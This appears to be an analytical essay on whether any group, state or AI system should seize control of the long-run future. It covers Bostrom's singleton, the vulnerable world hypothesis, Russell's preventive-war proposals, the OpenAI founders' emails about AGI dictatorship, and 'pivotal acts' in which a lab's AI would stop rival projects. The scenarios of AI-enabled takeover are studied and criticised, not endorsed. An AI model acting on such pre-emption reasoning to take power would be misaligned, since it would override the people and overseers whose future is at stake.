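# Should anyone take control of the long-run future? The arguments, and the record of industrial and communist attempts at central control

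## What it would mean to control the long-run future

The long-run future is everything that happens to civilisation over the next thousands to billions of years, including any settlement of space. Nobody controls it now, and writers in political philosophy and, more recently, the study of artificial intelligence disagree about whether anybody should. They fall into roughly three camps. Some hold that one group, state or system ought to take control, either because an uncontrolled future would go badly or because someone worse would otherwise take control first. Others want power to stay divided among several independent agencies that can check, outcompete or leave one another. A third camp wants a central authority with shared or limited powers.

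Many of these writers start from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, distinguish a weak form, on which it is among the key priorities of our time, from a strong form, on which it is the key priority. The standard argument, as they set it out, is that people matter morally no matter when they live, that there may be a vast number of future people, and that people today can sometimes predictably change how those future lives go, or whether they happen at all. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number of future people at 10¹⁴ if humanity never leaves Earth, about 10,000 for every person alive today, and at between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴⁵ once they allow for space settlement and digital minds. Schmidt and Barrett treat these figures with great caution. They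 also distinguish a medium version of longtermism, which covers only the next few thousand years because humanity may not last much longer, from a full version, which covers millions or billions of years.

The numbers enter the argument through expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. By the same calculation, an act that raised the chance of 10¹⁴ future people existing by one in a billion would be worth 100,000 lives. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic will care a great deal about who steers the future, even if their own influence is tiny. Not everyone accepts it, because some decision theories give less weight to minute probabilities, and on some views in population ethics it is not better for more happy people to exist.

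Longtermism doesn't specify who should steer the long-run future. A longtermist can dread a world ruler more than anyone else does, because the ruler's mistakes might last as long as the achievements.

### Singletons

A world with one authority at the top is usually called a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The domain must cover everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it. Many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were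 too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if nothing else could threaten the machine's existence or thwart its plans. Two of his examples have no ruler. In one, all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, and those values, together with the people who hold them, count as the agency. In the other, a self-enforcing moral code spreads because its followers favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone joins. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

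The inhabitants of a singleton could also pursue quite different goals and elect the people who set its policy, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and prone to expand, like a large bureaucracy, though some would be. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and he thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one.

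The breadth of the concept is useful, but people can easily mistake an argument that the world needs a singleton for an argument that it needs a world government, or even a ruler.

### Drift, steering and lock-in

If no one controls the long-run future, competition between actors may push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future". The spread of farming, which nobody decided on, is the main historical example. Land fed more people when farmed than when foraged, so farming communities outgrew their neighbours and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the foragers they displaced.

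Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. A world government is one way to avoid it, but strong coordination among many states might also be enough, as might a military balance that favoured defence so heavily that each community could ignore its competitors.

The essay *The Choice Transition* describes the opposite case, deliberate steering, in which an agent or coalition can anticipate new social and technological forces, cares about distant consequences, and coordinates well enough to decide which of those forces take hold. It lists earlier partial attempts, including the framing of the US constitution, the campaign to abolish slavery, the rise of communism and the founding of the United Nations, all of which had important unexpected consequences over the following decades. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate might steer successfully,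 since doing so would require neither omnipotence nor a single chooser.

A singleton can therefore exist without steering the long-run future. A world government that never looked past the next election would be a singleton and would still leave the long-run future to chance. It might even let itself lose power, because, as *The Choice Transition* points out, a singleton need not have any preferences about the long term. Controlling the long-run future requires both the power to prevail over rivals and the foresight to use that power across very long periods.

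Controlling the long-run future also requires durability. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as a regime or its values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill says the best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say lock-in happens at a given moment if the long-run outcome for some feature of the world was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards. This definition allows for continued change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its institutions might change many times over, but which of the two had won could still make a lasting difference to how good the future was. MacAskill objects to describing lock-in as a state that nobody is able to leave, because that excludes rulers who could change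 course at any time but never do, which he regards as a central case.

Only some forms of lock-in require a ruler. *What is Lock-In?*, a survey of definitions, describes three kinds of permanent dystopia identified by the philosopher Toby Ord: one that a small group enforces against everyone else's wishes, one that people do not want but cannot coordinate to change, and one that people want because they are misguided. Some lock-in might be desirable. The survey suggests a permanent rule against banning criticism as an example, but also notes that later generations may see values that seem safe to lock in today much as we now see slavery.

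The idea that one generation might settle the course of all later ones is old. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), a book that influenced *The Choice Transition*, C. S. Lewis imagined a caste of "Conditioners" who could shape later generations as they pleased. The question has become more pressing because several writers now think that advanced AI could make lasting control possible, perhaps soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher MacAskill estimates a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, very rapid progress driven by AI systems improving AI systems, begins within ten years. He expects many of the tools for lasting control to follow soon after. Because an intelligence explosion would be unprecedented, this one philosopher's estimate is only as reliable as his reasons for it.

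### Four questions about control

The phrase "central control" does not specify how someone gains control, who holds it, how much it covers or whether anyone can undo it. Two people who both favour it may therefore agree on almost nothing else.

Seizing control means gaining decisive power over others without their consent, by force, threat or stealth. Centralising control is broader and means moving decisions to one authority by any route, including a treaty, a vote or a merger. In Bostrom's account, an agency with a decisive technological lead might impose a singleton on everyone else, or broad support for one might build gradually, perhaps after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars.

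Some routes to control fit neither description well. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists power grabs alongside two slower processes. In one, economic forces could make a single firm or country so rich that it can buy or bypass existing institutions. In the other, most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. A company that outgrew the rest of the world by selling things people wanted would have gained control without seizing it or getting anyone's agreement to its rule.

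The holder of control over the long-run future might be a person, a party, a firm, a state, a coalition of states, an AI system, or some combination of people and AI systems making decisions together. The formal holder can differ from the people who give the orders. For example, a constitution may assign power to a whole people while a small committee exercises it. Control can also change hands later, if a coalition splits or a dictator takes over a party.

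Control can also vary in scope, from a narrow veto over a few dangers, such as engineered plagues, to wide control over the economy, the settlement of space and the values of later generations. Bostrom's discreet machine belongs near the narrow end. Someone who captured even the most powerful government today would still be far from the wide end. Hadshar observes that no institution today makes all the important decisions: no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

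Voters can dismiss a government and states can leave most treaties, but a singleton's control might be permanent. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge, and *The Choice Transition* describes a shift to effective steering as unlikely ever to reverse. Permanence is partly a matter of design, though. MacAskill envisages treaties between states that AI systems enforce, and not all of these would have to last indefinitely. If a later generation can take the power back, the harm from choosing the wrong holder may last decades; otherwise it affects everything that comes after.

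The answers can combine in almost any way. Central control includes both a treaty body that can veto one class of weapon and that its members can dissolve, and a conquering party that sets the output of every factory and can never lose office. Evidence against the party is not necessarily evidence against the treaty body.

### What would justify a seizure

Seizure is the hardest version to defend, because it overrides the people whose future is at stake. A defence of it needs five things to be true:

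1. The future without it would be poor.
2. The attempt would be likely enough to succeed.
3. Good rulers would end up in charge, and would stay good.
4. The centre would be able to run what it controls.
5. No more legitimate route would be available.

An unchosen future might turn out quite well, so showing that nobody controls the future does not establish that it would be poor. The odds of success matter because a failed attempt can do harm of its own. If other powers resist a bid for supremacy, the result could be a war that leaves everyone worse off. The requirement about rulers has two parts, and a movement might meet one without the other. Decent people can win power and then change, or lose it to colleagues who are better at fighting for it. Rulers also need the competence to run what they control, since even a well-meaning government could misallocate steel. Finally, if a treaty or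 a vote could secure the same protection, the case for taking control by force fails even if every other requirement is met.

If each of the five requirements had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent. They are probably not independent. For instance, the ruthlessness that helps a group to win may make it less likely to rule well. Whether one in three is good enough also depends on how far one trusts expected value. With 10¹⁴ or more lives at stake, someone who trusts it firmly might accept much worse odds, provided that a failed or corrupted attempt would not do as much harm as a successful one would do good.

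The camps disagree about which of the five assumptions hold. Supporters of one controlling power tend to stress how badly an uncontrolled future would go, and doubt that anything gentler will work in time. Defenders of divided power mostly attack the assumptions about good rulers and a capable centre. These assumptions can be tested against the history of planned economies and communist states. Those who favour a shared or limited authority usually grant that leaving the future uncontrolled is dangerous, but argue that such an authority can be established legitimately. This avoids the charge of seizing power, but it still requires a capable centre and officials who stay good.

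## The case for one controlling power

The case for a single controlling power rests on the worry that competition may lead to a future almost nobody would choose. This can happen even when the rivals are decent and well informed, because each would lose ground by stopping first. Bostrom lists four problems of this kind that may have no solution as long as many independent agencies share power at the top level of the world order.

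### Four problems for independent agencies

Arms races are the most familiar example. Two hostile states would both be safer and richer without some new weapon, but each does better by building it whatever its rival does. Building it alone lets a state dictate terms, and building it in response saves a state from having to accept them. So both build, and both end up poorer and in more danger. A treaty could fix this if each side could check that the other was keeping it, but no authority above them can inspect every laboratory and punish cheating. More states make the problem harder, since a single hold-out can draw all the others back into the race. Bostrom has in mind weapons that could cause extinction, including future ones based on nanotechnology, and he adds that arms races are costly even when no war follows.

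His second worry is a race to colonise space, which he bases on a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson. A colony can use its star's resources to live well or to launch the next, faster wave of ships. Colonies that put nearly everything into launches reach the unclaimed stars first, so they and their descendants come to occupy the frontier. If one colony holds back, a faster one takes whatever it leaves, so its restraint saves nothing. The settlers burn up most of what Bostrom calls the cosmic commons trying to claim it. An agreement signed on Earth would not help unless somebody could enforce it, across light years, on colonists who would gain by breaking it.

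Extreme inequality is less obviously a coordination problem. Bostrom imagines that one state, elite or individual gains a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. Suppose ten countries each have a one-in-ten chance of getting there first. Before anyone knows who will win, most of them should prefer a guaranteed tenth of the proceeds to a 10 per cent chance of everything and a 90 per cent chance of living at someone else's mercy. They could all sign an agreement to share, but nobody could force the winner to keep its word, so the agreement would give the others little protection. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created in advance could distribute the benefits more fairly. Since the winner might itself become a singleton, the inequality problem is mainly a reason to settle the terms early,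 while the parties are still equal enough to bargain.

Competition also changes who the competitors are, as it did when farmers displaced foragers. Suppose two communities of equal size could each grow by 2 per cent a year. One does, while the other diverts a tenth of that growth to music, leisure and friendship, and grows by 1.8 per cent. After 2,000 years the first is about 50 times the size of the second. The second community could try to persuade others to live as it does, but those who declined would eventually outnumber those who agreed. Bostrom sees no firm reason to think that such pressures always push in a desirable direction. A singleton could change the rules that determine which ways of life spread, which he calls the fitness function, perhaps by taxing the fastest growers.

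These problems call for very different amounts of power. Stopping an arms race takes inspectors and some means of punishing cheats, while holding back the fastest-growing way of life for thousands of years takes some power over how everybody lives. Bostrom himself treats a bad singleton as a major risk and says the cost of extra bureaucracy could exceed the gains from coordination.

### Moloch and the urn

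The best-known popular version of the argument is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for what he calls multipolar traps. In these, people compete over one thing, and anyone can get ahead by sacrificing some other value, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month without pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then one owner switches his filter off and earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others can see this and have the same incentive to switch theirs off, and if they all do, nobody earns anything again.

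A strict ruler could order everyone to run a filter. Alexander considers authoritarian government as a way out of the trap, but concludes that a society which restrained itself like this would probably lose to foreign civilisations that did not. Only a power with no competitors could safely protect things that don't help it compete. Alexander calls this power a Gardener, an entity that optimises for human values, and he hopes that a superintelligent AI could be one.

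A reply called *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and suggests that even 95 per cent selfishness would make the outlook much better. In the lake example, much depends on what the remaining 5 per cent does. If each owner merely values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, running the filter is worth about $51 a month to him, far less than it costs. But if a few owners care enough to monitor the water, and the rest will back a $300 fine, polluting no longer pays and nobody needs a Gardener. So Alexander's argument is strongest where no one can levy the fine, as between great powers or distant colonies.

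Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) adds a reason for urgency. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black one is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his threshold for devastation, which is the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but it keeps drawing and cannot put a discovery back. Nobody knows how many black balls there are. If one major invention in a thousand were black, there would be a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one black ball in a thousand inventions.

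Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. In the passage quoted in Robin Hanson's post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would make a bomb if arranged in the right way. Governments might ban nuclear physics, or try to remove all glass, metal and sources of current. If they failed, factions might fight on until nobody could assemble a bomb from the ruins. Even then the danger would return. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, an essay version of the argument, points out that survivors would remember the discovery or make it again once they had rebuilt their industry.

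The hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to stop individuals before they act, the world has limited ability to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, states would need much stronger preventive policing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which computers and human officers monitor for signs of an attack. Other black balls, such as a weapon that made it safe to strike first, would endanger the world through the actions of states, and preventing that would require global governance.

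Bostrom's claim is conditional, though it is often taken as a plea for a surveillance state. According to a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he calls mass surveillance necessary only given a particular kind of black ball, such as a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. He says that the reason for building up surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and then discusses the drawbacks. Even if the hypothesis is likely to be true, it supports only a power that can stop catastrophes. The urn model gives that power no reason to run the economy or decide what later generations should value, and it doesn't identify who should hold the power.

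### Better us than them

The pre-emption argument fills that gap. Its supporters reason that someone will take control anyway and that they would rule better than whoever else might, so they should take control first. This turns a general case for a singleton into a reason for one particular group to seize power, and it can persuade even people who would much prefer that nobody ruled.

Someone could conceivably take control of the long-run future. Bostrom extrapolates from a long trend towards larger units of organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, though he adds that some technologies, such as cryptography, might work against strong central control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a more specific route through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual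 work. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it ultimately follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make it a world government that nobody had voted for. The likelihood of this depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is. A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could step in.

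An example shows where the reasoning leads. Suppose that two contenders, A and B, can each bid for control. Each sincerely gives itself an 80 per cent chance of ruling well and its rival 30 per cent. A lone bidder wins. If both bid, they have equal odds of winning, but the race carries a 40 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves nothing worth ruling. If neither bids, power stays divided, and both think the future then has a 60 per cent chance of going well. A sees these chances of a good future:

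| | B bids | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A bids** | 33% | 80% |
| **A holds back** | 30% | 60% |

The 33 per cent is the 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by 55 per cent, the average of 80 and 30. A does better by bidding, whatever B does. B's table is the same with the names swapped, so both bid, and each then expects a 33 per cent chance of a good future, when the chance would have been 60 per cent if both had held back. This can happen even if both mean well and calculate correctly. Acting on the pre-emption argument therefore leads to the kind of destructive competition it was supposed to prevent.

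The argument depends mostly on the gap between 80 and 30. With those figures, A would still race a determined rival at any risk of disaster below about 45 per cent. Yet A and B cannot both be right about each other. If A noticed that B was just as sure of its own virtue and so gave them both 55 per cent, it would do better to hold back, whether or not B did. But sometimes the gap is real. Few people now blame the physicists who wanted the Allies to have an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did, although the German project turned out to be far from producing a weapon.

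The risk of disaster also depends on what the contenders believe about each other. Forethought warns that if a project might become a world government, countries outside it would be more likely to steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it. Forethought therefore favours a coalition of democracies under an interim agreement, with benefits and credible guarantees of sovereignty for outsiders. It accepts that control may fall to whoever comes first, but wants such a coalition to be first.

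### Russell and the atomic monopoly

The philosopher Bertrand Russell went to prison in 1918 for writing against the First World War, but between 1945 and 1948 he repeatedly proposed that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war. He thought that a nuclear arms race would end in catastrophe unless a world government controlled the major weapons. In a December 1947 lecture, described in The Spectator (1947), he dismissed all resolutions outlawing the bomb as futile because no system of inspection could stop countries from making it once a war had begun. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time, and Russell wanted the West to use that advantage before it disappeared.

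In an October 1945 article, Russell proposed a confederation that the Soviet Union would be pressed to join. He set four conditions for going to war with a state that refused: peaceful persuasion had failed, the war could be won without exhausting the victors, the world government was democratic, and the war's purpose was to make later wars less likely. The Soviet Union could have remained socialist, as Perkins (1994) notes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, but it would have given up the right to arm itself and make war. By December 1947 Russell was telling an audience in London that the West should form an alliance, invite Russia to join, and go to war if it declined. He was inclined to think Russia would give in.

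That expectation matters a great deal for judging him. Perkins distinguishes between an unconditional call for war, an ultimatum that one expects the other side to accept, and an ultimatum that one expects it to refuse. He finds that Russell publicly held the second position from 1945 to 1947 and never called for unconditional war. But Russell's confidence faded in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy. In a private letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected them to overrun western Europe and most of its educated people to die in labour camps, and he thought that the region would be lost to civilisation for centuries unless it could be defended. He still thought war would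 be worth it: "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established."

In three years he had gone from supporting a threat he expected to work to supporting a war he expected to devastate Europe. His goal was still world government, which he thought valuable enough to justify either.

Russell's later accounts are inconsistent. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a communist invention, but he also pointed readers to an earlier letter in which he had admitted hoping that threats would work. After Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954, Russell said he had forgotten it. When the BBC asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." In his autobiography he defended his 1948 view by saying he had thought Russia very likely to yield, which is the opposite of what he told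 Marseille. Perkins suspects a mixture of bad memory and embarrassment about the letter. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* is more favorable to him, treating his policy as a conditional threat meant to prevent war and finding no attempt at a cover-up.

The strategists Russell consulted had told him that in a few years the West would be stronger and Russia would still have no atomic bomb. The West learned of the Soviet bomb about sixteen months after he wrote to Marseille. A quick and fairly safe victory was no longer possible, so the policy no longer made sense. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* describes a considerable delay before his anti-communism eased. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, he still wanted world government but pursued it by different means, first asking neutral countries to mediate and later helping to lead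 the movement against nuclear weapons.

In 1948 Russell had seen three possibilities: a short war soon, a terrible one later, or submission. An armed and often dangerous coexistence followed instead, and it ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union and without a nuclear war. The pre-emption argument was therefore wrong on this occasion to assume that the only alternatives were to strike first or lose, though this doesn't prove that the danger was small, since the world may have been lucky. Gentler options were also available at the time. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Russians and, if they refused, starting without them while still trying to win them over. Russell had suggested something less ambitious in the same 1945 article, an American-led defensive alliance much like the later NATO.

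### The founders of OpenAI

Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the pre-emption argument in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI launched as a non-profit that December. The email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages from Musk's later lawsuit and from OpenAI's own releases.

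The rival they had in mind was DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that Demis Hassabis led. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research lead, was urging his colleagues to secure an overwhelming hardware advantage so that they could set the initial conditions for AGI. The same month Musk forwarded an article on China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that the non-profit should give way to a company in 2018 and, at an unspecified date, to a government project. These messages appear in a selection that OpenAI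 (2024) published during its court fight with Musk.

The founders then used this argument against one another. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded majority ownership of the new company, absolute control and the post of chief executive. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent him an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which recalled his fear that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship and objected to a structure that could make Musk the dictator. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that he might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations showed otherwise. They also questioned Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Musk's reply from the same day, in which he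 said he had had enough.

Musk left the board in 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. People who had set out to keep one laboratory from dominating AI had therefore started two more. Competition among three may still be safer than a Google monopoly would have been. The emails show that the founders shared a fear of dictatorship and agreed that nobody should have absolute control of AGI, but could not agree on whom to trust with a company that might build it.

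Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. By October 2025 the claims at issue in OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) were breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had done what he alleged, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No appeals court appears to have ruled by early October 2026. A separate antitrust suit against OpenAI by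 two of Musk's companies was still under way in September, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI non vedrà l'accordo segreto tra X, SpaceXAI e Apple* (2026) reported.

### Pivotal acts

Some researchers who fear that AI could destroy humanity have proposed a narrower kind of pre-emption, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. In its usual form, the first group to build a powerful AI that it can control uses the system to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The aim is to remove the immediate danger and give humanity time to decide what to do next, and the group need not govern afterwards.

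The reasoning resembles Bostrom's about black balls. If ten groups will soon be able to build such a system, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 35 per cent. A group that wants to prevent a disaster therefore has to keep the other nine from causing one, as well as being careful itself.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory that intends to shut down everyone else's projects by force gives its competitors and their governments good reason to distrust it. They become less willing to share safety research or agree to slow down, and more anxious to reach powerful AI first. In the example above, announcing a bid leads B to stop holding back. Secrecy offers limited protection, because employees leave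 and rivals can infer a laboratory's intentions from what it builds.

Critch allows that the world may need some decisive change to make AI safe, but argues that many institutions working in the open could bring it about without a unilateral act. Supporters of a pivotal act doubt that those institutions would move in time. If they are right, the plan might still be justified, but it shortens the deadline for everyone, including the careful group that made it.

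## The argument from enormous stakes and Pascal's mugging

The argument from enormous stakes can be used to justify seizing control of the long-run future even if the attempt is unlikely to succeed. If the future may hold astronomically many lives, even a minute chance of steering it well seems to outweigh anything that people could lose today, including the lives of those who would die in a war for supremacy. The philosophers who supplied the numbers did not use them to defend a seizure, but each premise has respectable defenders, and simple arithmetic leads from the premises to the conclusion that a seizure is justified.

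### How many lives are at stake

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) gives three estimates of how much life the future could hold. For the lowest, he assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which allows for 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. If biological humans spread through the reachable universe, he estimates at least 10³⁴ years of life. For the highest, which comes from a 2003 paper of his, he assumes that most future minds will run on computers, which allows for at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

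Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. On his lowest estimate, reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. He then gives his highest estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right and shrinks the reduction to a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He says this is still worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives (10²⁰ lives). A reader who tried to reproduce this sum asked for help in *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Bostrom's premises actually give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times his published figure. The numbers are so large that even an error of this size makes no difference to the conclusion.

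The estimates matter only to someone who accepts certain views about value. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. The philosopher Nick Beckstead reduces the matter to four questions in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*. He argues that it is important that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing adds no less value than the last, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value even in one-off gambles with low odds and high stakes. Rejecting any of these claims can shrink the stakes enormously. For example, at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life lived 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today.

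Bostrom's own conclusion is a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for altruists with limited resources and says it has no absolute validity, since there are other moral ends. His definition of existential catastrophe also covers more than extinction. Humanity might survive but stagnate for ever, for example under a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A seizure of control that went wrong could therefore itself be the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and all 10⁵² lives would then count against it.

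### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however small the chance of receiving it. Critics usually reply that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards for different choices cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) described a version of the argument with finite stakes.

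In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets it. With only two arrows, that number would be 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, it would be a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But under the formal version of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky had in mind, the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Since a very short program can describe a very large number, the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks, and anyone who simply multiplies the two will pay. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he worried that an AI designed to follow the calculation would pay, and he had no satisfactory solution.

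Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue in which Pascal is the victim. This Pascal values every happy day equally, sets no upper limit on total value, doesn't discount the future and isn't averse to risk. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Pascal by magic tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and would keep any promise, however generous. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days for the one he gives up. He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

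Pascal's mistake may have been to give every promise the same probability, whatever its size. Earlier in the dialogue he says the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that the mugger doesn't object. If Pascal's confidence fell at least as fast as the promises rose, no promise would be big enough to justify handing over his wallet.

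Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, avoids this problem by taking the prize from published research on existential risk instead of from the mugger's imagination. In a pub, a stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. He says the brewery that makes the pub's beer also makes vaccines, and will finish the cure in time only if someone buys one more pint. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the rest of the story one in a million. Buying the pint therefore has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives, or ten lives on average, for about £2. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out later anyway, but the pint would still save a tenth of a life on average, so he buys it.

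The stranger then points out that Pascal will face the same problem for the rest of his life. Driving to one shop rather than another slightly changes the chance of a collision with an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally good story about the other shop. But the two probabilities are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and with stakes this high, even the smallest difference determines which shop he should choose, though nobody can estimate these effects.

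Revolutionaries could adapt the stranger's speech and claim that, if given absolute power, they would have at least a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives. Their opponents could make the same claim about themselves, with just as many lives at stake.

### A test for seizing control

A simple inequality helps to show how much the size of the future contributes to the case for a seizure. It is only an illustration, and none of these philosophers proposed it. Set the value of the best possible future at 1 and the value of an empty one at 0. Then let

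- *u* be the expected value of the future if nobody makes the attempt,
- *s* be the chance that the attempt succeeds,
- *g* be the chance that the resulting ruler is good and brings about the best future,
- *b* be the value of the future under a bad ruler, which may be negative, and
- *c* be the value that a failed attempt destroys.

Seizing control has the higher expected value only if

*s*[*g* + (1 − *g*)*b*] + (1 − *s*)(*u* − *c*) > *u*

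The first term covers success and the second covers failure. The chance that someone else will seize control is already part of *u*, so the pre-emption argument works by lowering *u*.

Whether the best future holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵², that number multiplies every term on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels out.

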